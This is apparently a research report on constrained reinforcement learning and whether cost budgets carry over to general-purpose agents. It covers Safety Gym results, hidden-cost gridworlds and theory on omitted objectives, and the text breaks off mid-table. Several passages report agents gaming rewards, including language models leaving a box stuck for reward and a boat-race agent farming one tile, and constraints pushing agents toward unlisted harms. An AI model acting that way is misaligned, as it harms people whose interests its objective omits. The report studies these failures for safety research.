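# Does cost-constrained reinforcement learning carry over to general-purpose AI agents?

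## Costs, budgets and the question of transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings change in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. One complete run is called an episode. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts this network to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) traces the method from control problems and games to its present use in tuning language models on human feedback.

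Rewards are poorly suited to specifying what an agent must not do. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point per parcel and its designer wants it to stop knocking people over. The designer can subtract a penalty for each collision, but nobody can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. This is one reason Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for constraints instead in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In constrained reinforcement learning, the reward measures performance on the task, and a separate cost function measures unwanted behavior at each step or in each episode. A person then sets a budget, which is the largest average cost the policy may incur.

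The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a budget for each cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write π for a policy, R(π) for the total reward it earns in an average episode, C(π) for the total cost it incurs in an average episode, and d for the budget. The problem is then:

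maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

### From a budget to a price

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number, so most methods fold the constraint into the objective. Take a weight λ, zero or larger, and form the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the budget. If the policy is within budget, the smallest value L can take over all λ ≥ 0 is the plain reward, reached at λ = 0. If it is over budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. A policy that makes this smallest value as large as possible therefore solves the original problem.

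The problem is easier to solve in practice if λ is fixed before the agent chooses a policy. The agent then maximizes L(π, λ) over all policies, and the maximum is D(λ). This is an ordinary learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost. D(λ) is never below the true optimum, because L(π, λ) for the best policy within budget is at least that policy's reward. The λ that minimizes D(λ) therefore gives the tightest upper bound on the optimum.

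In many optimization problems a gap remains between that ceiling and the true optimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that there is no gap here if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every budget with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the fact that, for any two policies and any proportion, there is a third policy whose reward and cost are the weighted averages of theirs. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and λ is the slope of that curve at the chosen budget. The gap may return when constraints must hold despite uncertainty about the model of the environment, which matters for agents in unfamiliar surroundings. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) deals with this case.

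To find λ, training moves it downhill on D. The slope of D at λ is d − C(π), which gives the update

new λ = max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent overspends and falls while it underspends. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a form of memory, a running tally of how far past behavior missed the requirement.

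### Two policies and a budget of one

For example, an agent can choose between two policies and has an average cost budget of 1 per episode. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, and policy B earns 6 at no cost. If the agent plays A in a fraction p of its episodes, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is 2p. The budget limits p to at most one half, so the agent does best by playing each policy half the time, for an average reward of 8.

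The Lagrangian gives the same answer. Policy A scores 10 − λ(2 − 1) = 10 − λ, and policy B scores 6 − λ(0 − 1) = 6 + λ. D(λ) is the larger of the two scores, and its minimum is 8, at λ = 2, where they are equal. This value of λ is also the rate at which reward would rise with the budget. Each extra unit of budget would add 2 units of reward, up to a budget of 2, where the agent could play A all the time and the constraint would no longer limit it.

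At λ = 2 the policies tie, and so does every mix of them, so the right multiplier alone does not determine how often the agent should play A. In training, the multiplier's oscillation determines this. With a step size of 0.3, the multiplier climbs from 0 to 2.1 in seven rounds while the agent plays A. B then becomes the better reply, one round of B lowers the multiplier to 1.8, and the agent alternates from there. The agent plays the right mix on average over rounds, though not in any single round. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a case where this is unavoidable. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. At almost any fixed weights the best policy violates the requirement, and at the one exception all policies tie. They conclude that the policy at an arbitrary round of such training cannot in general be assumed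 optimal.

The equal mix uses the entire budget. The optimal policy does this whenever the multiplier at the optimum is above zero, because any unused budget could have allowed more reward. The agent would have left some of the budget unused only if A's cost had been below 1. The objective does not favor less harm over more as long as the policy stays within the budget.

For some harms that is quite reasonable. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. Motor wear and energy use fit this description, but killing a bystander does not.

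### What a budget on an average permits

If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a policy's average cost is its probability of catastrophe. A budget of 0.01 then permits one catastrophe in every hundred episodes. If taking that risk increases reward, the optimal policy uses the whole budget. A fleet that completes 100,000 episodes a day can therefore cause 1,000 catastrophes a day and still satisfy the constraint.

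Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 1,000 lowers the permitted rate to one in 100,000, but this still allows some catastrophes, and somebody has to choose the rate. Putting several harms into one cost function creates a further problem, because a reduction in one harm can offset an increase in another. Suppose a scratch costs 1, a catastrophe costs 100, and the budget is 1 per episode. An agent that scratches something in every episode and an agent that never scratches anything but causes a catastrophe once in a hundred episodes both have an average cost of 1, so the constraint treats them as equally acceptable.

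Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a similar example with graded costs. A policy has a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten reaches four times that budget. The multiplier does not correct for this because its update uses only the average. Two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same adjustment, whether the harm is spread evenly across episodes or concentrated in a few.

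### Stricter constraints and what they need from the cost signal

Researchers have long known this and have proposed other constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven, some of which limit an expected value while others must hold with probability one. Stricter constraints usually reduce reward. They also place greater demands on the cost signal, which may be the bigger problem for a general-purpose agent (an AI system that carries out many kinds of task in the real world through software tools or a robot body).

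**A budget of zero.** Setting d = 0 comes closest to an outright prohibition, but when costs cannot be negative, it also removes the slack the theory relies on. A result in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) caps the best multiplier at the reward lost by switching from the optimum to some safer policy, divided by that policy's slack. In the two-policy example the cap is (8 − 6)/1 = 2, which equals the best multiplier. With a zero budget no policy has any slack, so the cap disappears. If allowing a very small amount of risk adds a lot of reward, the multiplier may have to grow without bound. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), which concerns agents that learn from data another policy collected, proves that without slack no method can ensure zero violation.

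Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that, in practice, an agent with a budget near zero often either stops improving or exceeds the budget anyway. An episode may contain thousands of steps, any of which can break the limit, and the total cost gives little information about which action was responsible. With a budget of exactly zero, C(π) − d can never be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the signal wrongly flags one harmless episode in two hundred regardless of what the agent does, no policy complies, and the growing multiplier pushes the agent toward the behavior that triggers the fewest flags, which may be doing nothing.

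Instead of capping the total cost of an episode, the designer can cap the cost at each step. This is stricter, but it can take effect too late. When a car is a meter from the wall, it may have no permitted action left. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the predicted future cost of each action in each state the agent visits, so that the car has to brake while it can still stop in time. Wachi and colleagues analyze another method, which adds the remaining budget to the state. This turns a limit on the episode's total cost into a limit on the cost of the next step, given the cost so far. Both methods need a cost that is reported step by step. The predictive method also needs accurate predictions in dangerous states, about which a well-behaved agent has little data because it seldom visits them.

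A **chance constraint** limits the probability that anything forbidden happens during an episode, however often it happens. An average budget can imply such a limit. If each unsafe step counts as 1, the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them, so a budget of 0.01 keeps the chance at or below 0.01. But limiting the chance to 0.01 doesn't keep the expected number that low. A robot that gets stuck in a danger zone for fifty steps in one episode out of a hundred has a chance of only 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and extend a training method to handle chance constraints directly. They used it to train controllers in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran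 the controllers on the real machines without further training.

In their main theorem, Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe never violates its constraint during training by more than the sum of two terms. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as the agent gathers more episodes. The second comes from bias in the estimates, which more episodes do not reduce. Mestres and colleagues had in mind bias from shortcuts in popular training algorithms, but the bound holds for a constant error from any source, including a cost signal that reads too low. They add that several of the theorem's assumptions do not hold in their own robot experiments, so the hardware results are evidence that the method works but not proof that the bound applied.

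A chance constraint requires a reliable way to judge whether each whole episode failed, and it requires very many episodes. A policy that fails once in a hundred episodes still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 299 without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million episodes without a failure.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth. In Tetteh and Fleming's illustration it is 100, where the plain average was 10. They measured it for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a budget of 25 and 100 test episodes per trained policy. The worst tenth of episodes cost, on average, between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on their plain average, so constraining only the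 average does not fully explain the overruns. A clearer example is the algorithm constrained policy optimization, whose policies on one task had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but a worst-tenth cost of 139.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to control the tail with four families of stricter constraints. In navigation among many hazards, reward collapsed before the tail came within budget. In simulated running, where the cost counted steps above a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within budget and kept the reward. They argue that the tail can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common enough to learn from. That is plausible but hard to confirm from these data, because the methods succeeded only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks.

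CVaR adds very little unless costs measure severity. If the cost is always 0 or 1 and one episode in a hundred ends in catastrophe, the worst tenth of episodes averages 0.1, which is ten times the overall average, so limiting one also limits the other. CVaR also discards most of the data, and in a test of 100 episodes the estimate uses only ten of them. The costs that matter most here come from rare events, and *BCPPO* (2026) points out that rare events leave some costs with little data.

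Similar work has begun for language models. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that the usual constrained training of chatbots limits only the expected cost, which guarantees nothing about the worst answers. They compare the new model's distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and aim for lower costs at every level, from the mildest answers to the worst. The quantity they constrain adds up the levels at which the new model has lower costs and counts the others as zero. They acknowledge that this does not by itself guarantee an improvement at every level, and a model could pass by improving only its milder answers.

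### Three tests of transfer

All of these constraints take the cost function as given. That is reasonable in a simulator, which tracks the position of every object, so a programmer can write a line of code that returns 1 when the robot touches a vase. This cost is exact because the code defines it. A general-purpose agent works where no program holds the full state of the world, so the question of whether the method transfers starts with the cost function. This report divides that question into three tests, which it uses throughout.

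One question for transfer is whether anyone can write the forbidden outcome as a cost. Ray and colleagues think cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. They derive this from the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximizing a sum of numerical rewards can capture all goals and purposes. That hypothesis is conditional, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what it requires of goals in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Some safety rules are hard to express as a cost per step. "Always stay able to get back to where you started" concerns what the agent could do, which its actual steps may not reveal, and Wachi and colleagues leave rules of this kind outside their framework. More often the obstacle is practical. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) treat writing as a CMDP in which the state is the text so far and the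 action is the next word or word fragment. The formalism fits well, but they argue that the constraints are hard to write by hand because what counts as harmful is complex and depends on context, so they learn the constraints from texts labeled safe or unsafe.

*Can the training system or an overseer measure the cost when it matters?* Training needs a cost figure for every episode before the next update, and a limit that applies in every state needs one at every step. Outside a simulator, the figure usually comes from a cost model, a neural network trained on human or machine labels to estimate the cost, or from a scorer, an existing classifier or language model used for the same purpose without special training. Either may be wrong, and may consistently overestimate or underestimate the cost. The harm may also become known too late. When a software agent deletes a folder, the harm depends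 on whether a backup exists, and the owner may not find out for weeks.

*Does the cost cover the harms that occur?* An unlisted harm is a harmful outcome missing from both the cost function and the labels behind it. Its cost is zero, the same as for harmless behavior, so it does not affect any multiplier. A constraint can even make such harms more frequent. Add to the earlier example a policy C, which earns 9 at a listed cost of 0 but does some unlisted damage. Without a constraint, the agent plays A in every episode, since A earns 10. With a budget of 1, it splits its episodes between A and C and earns 9.5. With a budget of 0, it plays C in every episode. Each reduction in the budget lowers the measured cost and increases the unlisted damage, and the agent never plays B, the only harmless policy.

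On the optimistic view, the method transfers, because a rule such as "do not strike a person" stays the same across tasks, and trained models can now estimate costs that no programmer could write down. Developers can then improve how they measure harm without changing the budgets and multipliers.

A sceptic would say that constrained training limits only the harm measured by the signal it is given, and that it has worked in simulators because those signals were designed to be exact and complete. For an agent acting in the real world, most of the problem is specifying and detecting harms, which a constraint does not do.

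## Safety Gym: costs written by hand and always visible

Safety Gym is a good test of the sceptic's claim because its designers wrote every cost themselves and the simulator reports each one exactly. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI built this set of simulated robot tasks to compare algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, and released it in November 2019. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the method with a self-driving car whose penalty for collisions rises until its collision rate is acceptable.

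The benchmark has three robots and three tasks. Point slides around on a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls in each. In Goal the robot reaches a marked area, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it pushes a box into a marked area. On the way it should avoid five kinds of hazard: danger zones (circles on the floor that it can cross), vases (small blocks that stand for fragile objects), rigid pillars, wrong buttons, and "gremlins" (moving objects). Every pairing of robot and task comes in an easier and a harder constrained version, which makes 18 constrained environments. Nine more have no hazards, so that researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task itself. The simulator shuffles the layout before each episode so the robot cannot memorize a route.

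At every step, the simulator checks positions and contacts against a hand-written list of penalized behaviors. It returns a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something on the list and 0 if it is not.

By default, Safety Gym computes the robot's "lidar" readings from the simulator's list of objects instead of tracing simulated laser beams. It writes the objects' directions and distances into the robot's input, with a separate sensor for each kind of object, so the robot never has to distinguish a vase from the box it should push. Both the training algorithm and the policy therefore get their information about hazards from the program that created them.

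### The budget held, at a high price in reward

Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5 percent of its time doing something unsafe. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. They compared five algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are standard methods that keep each update to the policy small, and both ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the multiplier described in the previous section. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) computes a new penalty from scratch at every update.

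Three measurements describe each training run, all relative to plain PPO:

- Return is the average reward per episode at the end of training, divided by PPO's.
- Violation is the amount by which the final average cost exceeds 25, divided by the amount by which PPO's exceeds it. A policy within budget has a violation of zero.
- Cost rate is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps, again relative to PPO. It includes the harm the robot did while learning.

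For example, if PPO finishes with a cost of 125 per episode, it is 100 over budget. An algorithm with a violation of 0.026 in that environment is then 2.6 over budget. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Measurement | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.331 | 0.784 |
| Violation | 1.0 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.593 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.646 |

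The two Lagrangian methods removed about 98 percent of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds its cost limit below every agent that stays within it, so by their rule CPO did worst of the three. This surprised them because CPO had beaten a Lagrangian method in earlier work. They blame approximation errors in CPO's updates.

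The results behind these averages varied widely between environments. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35 percent of PPO's reward in the easier versions and 13 percent in the harder ones. With Doggo, its return was 0.0 and its violation was only 0.021. Plain PPO had taught Doggo to walk, and the Lagrangian methods had earned a fair amount of reward with Point, but neither Lagrangian method could teach Doggo to walk while avoiding hazards. A robot that doesn't travel rarely hits anything, so a low violation is weak evidence of success unless the return is also reasonable.

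The cost rate matters for transfer too. At the permitted rate, a run of 10 million steps contains 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. These events do no harm in a simulator, but an agent that learned to respect other people's files this way would have to destroy many of them first.

### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

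The software under Safety Gym lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark with more robots, speed limits, camera input and multi-robot tasks, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Programmers still define the costs in code. *SteinGate* (2026) uses the new version to test a method aimed at rare, severe violations. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of its tasks, where the standard budget is still 25.

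In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on a faster simulator, with eight tasks, some inherited and some new, at three levels of difficulty. They trained seven safety methods for 500 million steps per run, with ten runs per setting. The results still resemble those of 2019, and no method was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian finished within budget in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which increases a penalty when the agent breaks the constraint, came first in eight combinations but stayed within budget in only 71 percent of the 24.

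Tomilin and colleagues' results also help explain why constrained agents get less reward. Changing a single PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three constrained methods on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Some of the lost reward therefore comes from poor tuning, and Ray and colleagues had warned that their hand-tuned settings were probably not optimal. Tomilin and colleagues also found that three runs per setting, the number used in 2019, leave a margin of error of about 40 percent of the mean on their tasks. Averaging over 18 environments narrows that margin, but the difference between 0.24 and 0.331 in the 2019 results still deserves little weight. The drop from 1.0 to either figure is too large to be sampling error.

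Some of the loss in reward is real, however. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the budget from 25 to 15, PPO-Lagrangian lost more reward than it gained when they raised the budget to 35. This is consistent with theory, because the best attainable reward is a concave function of the budget.

Two further experiments are closer to the situation of a general-purpose agent. In the first, Tomilin and colleagues replaced the convenient sensors with camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy, not even unconstrained PPO. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward and no longer kept reliably to the budget. The cost signal was as exact as before and only the robot's observations were worse, so a perfect cost function is not enough if the policy cannot recognize the hazard in time.

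The second experiment trained a policy first without constraints and then with one. Developers of general-purpose agents often work in this order, teaching skills first and restrictions later. This order helped on a walking task, where agents trained under the constraint from the start had been too cautious. On a task with a robot arm, every method but one ended over the cost limit.

### The objection of 2019 and the reply

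Ray and colleagues knew that many safety researchers doubted constrained reinforcement learning, and they devoted a section of their paper to the objection. It starts from the alignment problem, which is how to get an agent to behave as its user intends. In reinforcement learning, this is largely a problem of writing the reward, because a reward function that looks correct can still produce unsafe behavior. Constrained reinforcement learning needs a reward function and usually cost functions too, and people can make mistakes in both. On this view, the method is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

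Many safety researchers share this objection and want to avoid writing safety rules by hand, because they expect such rules to miss some unsafe behavior or accidentally encourage other harm. Some derive the agent's objective from human data, such as people's choices between two examples of behavior. Others give the agent a general preference for keeping side effects small.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with this program, because any technique that learns a reward function from people can also learn a cost function from them. They also conjecture that separating costs from rewards makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and helps agents meet them more robustly. They argue that learning algorithms need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem, and that the division into "do"s and "don't"s is useful structure. For example,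 a learned cost for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever a robot is building, while a reward learned for assembling widgets would be of little use for assembling doodads.

The reply shows that nobody has to write the cost by hand, but this answers only part of the objection. A cost learned from people can also contain mistakes and omissions, and the constraint will enforce the flawed cost just as strictly. That leaves the conjecture that a prohibition learned once can be reused everywhere. If it is true, constraints would be valuable even if they don't solve alignment.

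The rule against striking people does stay the same from one factory to the next, but a learned cost function may not detect violations equally well in each. It is trained on particular examples, and a network that recognizes a blow from a robot arm on an assembly line may not recognize one from a reversing forklift. Some prohibitions also depend on the task. Safety Gym penalizes the robot for pressing a button when another button is lit, but pressing the lit button is the robot's goal. A cost function for this hazard has to depend on the current goal, so the prohibition is no easier to transfer than the goal itself.

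The 2019 paper did not test the conjecture but proposed two transfer experiments for later work. One changes the safety requirements while keeping the task, and the other changes the task while keeping the requirements, to find out whether the agent stops behaving cautiously as it learns the new task. Both would measure whether a policy adapts, because Safety Gym would supply an exact cost in the new setting. The conjecture is about whether a learned cost still identifies harm after the task changes. Later studies have at least shown that learned costs can work in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for example, agents trained on a learned cost ended close to the true budget.

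Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, took a position close to the sceptic's two years later in a doctoral dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021). The dissertation describes Safety Gym as useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed but useless for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude and represent only a small part of what can go wrong. Achiam adds that even the best constrained algorithm will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first collected correct medical data and ways of measuring errors.

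Achiam nevertheless defends writing safety requirements down. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers cannot foresee everything either, so they analyze hazards early, review the design at fixed points and check each safety claim. Some alignment researchers conclude that these older methods no longer apply because behavior is hard to specify, which Achiam considers a serious mistake. The comparison supports explicit constraints as one part of a larger process. It gives less support to a training run with a list of costs that nobody revisits, because engineers in those fields do not work that way.

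### A vase that costs nothing

Safety Gym itself contains an example of the omission that the objection predicts. In Goal1, the easier version of the Goal task, the robot can hit a vase without adding to the cost. The same is true of a pillar in Push1. In the harder versions, hitting these objects does add to the cost. The designers did this deliberately to create two levels of difficulty, but it makes the vase in Goal1 an unlisted harm, even though the simulator tracks its exact position.

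Suppose a danger zone lies between the robot and its goal. The straight route takes 20 steps, five of them inside the zone. A detour on the left takes 24 steps and knocks over the vase, and a detour on the right takes 30 steps and touches nothing. Without a constraint, the robot drives straight through the zone. If the budget is tight enough to rule that out, the best policy is to take the left detour and knock over the vase. The constraint has then replaced a listed harm with an unlisted one, as with policy C in the previous section.

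None of the three measurements counts collisions with the vase, so how often this happens in Goal1 is unknown. It may be rare, because there is only one vase and pushing it may slow the robot down. The pillar in Push1 does not move at all, so avoiding it helps the robot finish its task sooner. In such cases the reward protects the object only incidentally, and only as long as hitting it slows the robot down.

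Ray and colleagues combined all the harms that do appear on the list into one cost with one budget. Each step costs 1 if anything unsafe happens. Standing in a danger zone for 25 steps uses the entire budget, and hitting a vase for one step uses one twenty-fifth of it. A robot that is already in a danger zone can hit a vase without adding to the cost, because that step already costs 1. Mild and grave harms are therefore interchangeable, like the scratches and catastrophes in the previous section.

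This second problem is fairly easy to fix, because the simulator also reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard and the theory allows a separate budget for each. Somebody then has to decide how much of each harm to allow, but the robot can no longer offset a collision with a gremlin by staying out of danger zones. Separate budgets don't protect the vase in Goal1, because it has no cost to limit.

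### Scoring what the agent cannot see

An earlier benchmark, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), did measure harms of this kind. It consists of grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells, each with two scores. The agent receives the reward but never sees the performance function, which measures what the designers really want. Leike and colleagues call it a robustness problem when the two scores are the same and a specification problem when they differ.

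In one specification problem, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. On the short path, it pushes the box somewhere it can never move it back from. On a longer path, it pushes the box aside reversibly. The hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both earned high rewards without taking into account what happened to the box.

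Another of their worlds resembles Safety Gym. A robot that is not waterproof crosses an island, and at every step it receives its distance from the water as a safety signal. Both algorithms entered the water more than 100 times while learning to reach the goal, because neither had a mechanism for using the signal. Constrained training provides such a mechanism, and it could handle the box just as well if someone added the box's position to the cost. But Leike and colleagues say an agent trained using the hidden score would not count as progress, because they want methods that also work for side effects nobody has specified.

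They also observe that robustness problems tend to correct themselves and specification problems do not. An agent that falls into lava loses reward and so has a reason to improve, whereas an agent with a faulty reward function gets no signal that anything is wrong. Costs have the same problem, because the multiplier responds when the agent exceeds its cost budget but not when it breaks a vase that is missing from the list of costs.

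In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these worlds to text and tested four language models on them, including GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3. In the world with the box, all four models scored between 6.4 and 9.5 points lower on the hidden score than on the reward. If the penalties are still 5 and 10 points, the models left the box stuck in well over half of their episodes. The gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward.

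The prompts showed the models only the grid, their own position and the available moves, so these results do not show whether a model would ignore a rule it had been told. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a different environment, a boat race in which an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Telling one Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, while the other version inferred the goal without being told and reached 48. A capable agent may therefore avoid some harms that its cost function leaves out, through its understanding of what people want rather than through the constraint.

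### What optimization does to things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how bad an omission can become. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

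Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

One example of the model is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer cares about their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

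That loss is moderate because well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any level of utility, however terrible, full optimization leaves the person at or below that level if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true of every incomplete objective exactly when the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is always compact, which here means closed and bounded. In practical terms, a change that goes far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, it is enough that each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes, as its amount increases.

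The paper is about objectives and does not discuss cost budgets, but a hard limit on a listed harm fits easily into its model as a higher floor for one attribute. Suppose the designer of the recommender requires diversity to be at least 5. The system then ends with about 6.1 each of revenue and engagement and 5 of diversity. The constraint helps, raising the total from 14.1 to 17.2, but there is still no well-being, because neither the objective nor the constraint mentions it. The main theorem also still applies, because it allows the other attributes' floors to be anywhere. One omitted attribute with a low enough floor is therefore enough for disaster, however many harms the designer lists.

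Constraints can increase unlisted harm, as noted earlier, but in this example the constraint could not make well-being any worse because the unconstrained system had already reduced it to nothing. Constraints push an agent toward unlisted harms when they rule out a better option it previously had, as with the robot that used to drive through the danger zone.

How far the theorem applies to real agents depends on three assumptions. The first is that the agent gains something by sacrificing the omitted attribute. A vase in a far corner of the room is safe, because breaking it saves no time. The second is that optimization continues to the limit, and an algorithm that cannot teach Doggo to walk is far from that limit. The third is that the attribute has a low floor, and the worst that can happen in Goal1 is one broken vase. All three assumptions are weak in Safety Gym, so the benchmark provides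 little evidence of how serious omissions can be. They are more plausible for a capable agent with access to a company's computers, where skipping a safeguard often saves time and the possible damage is large. A budget on average cost is also looser than the hard floor in this argument. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* from NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, mentions reviewers' doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

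Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The second is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. Each short stretch of optimization then leaves the person better off, provided that the robot only gives up one thing to gain another and the objective always contains the attributes that matter most at the moment. In the worst case, where the robot destroys things for no benefit, replacing the objective does not help, and the person does best to switch the robot off at once.

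That guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and not to interfere with their attempts to correct it. The person also has to see what has happened to the attributes that the objective omits. Safety Gym's designers could see this. They knew about the vases and gave them a cost in Goal2.

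## Costs learned from feedback in simulated control

Someone watching a Safety Gym robot could object to a broken vase without writing any code. If a cost model can learn from such objections, programmers don't need to anticipate every harm before training starts. For this to work, the labels must contain enough information to recover a cost, and the learned cost must remain correct when the agent moves somewhere new.

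### From labeled stretches to a cost for each state

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that a person has set the budget but nobody has written the cost. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a number of episodes.
2. An evaluator, either a person or a program, looks at some of these episodes, divided into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
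3. A cost model learns from all the labels so far to give each combination of state and action a cost of 0 or 1.
4. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the rewards and the estimated costs.

The third step is difficult because each label covers a segment of many states, of which perhaps only one is unsafe. The obvious way to estimate the probability that a segment is safe is to multiply the estimated probabilities for its steps, but this makes training unstable on long segments because the product approaches zero. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004.

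RLSF instead gives every state in a segment that segment's label and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. The ideal classifier estimates the probability that a state is safe as the share of its appearances that are in safe segments. If that share is below one half, the state gets a cost of 1. Suppose a robot crosses a harmless corner in ten episodes and later hits a wall in six of them. With one label per episode, the corner's share is 0.4, so it wrongly gets a cost of 1. The error should shrink as the policy improves and more of the episodes that include the corner end safely.

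Chirra and colleagues prove that these errors never make the learned cost lower than the true cost. An unsafe state makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so it never appears in a safe segment and always gets a cost of 1. Only harmless states can be misjudged. A policy that meets the budget on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost. The proof assumes faultless labels and feedback on every state, and it applies to the ideal classifier, which a neural network only approximates. The "true" cost is also defined by what the evaluator considers unsafe.

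The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, which was trained on the true cost, on six tasks with a budget of zero. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by episode length. Each episode got a single label.

| Task | Violation rate, true cost | Violation rate, RLSF | Return, true cost | Return, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0.40% | 1.90% | 45.3 | 36.4 |
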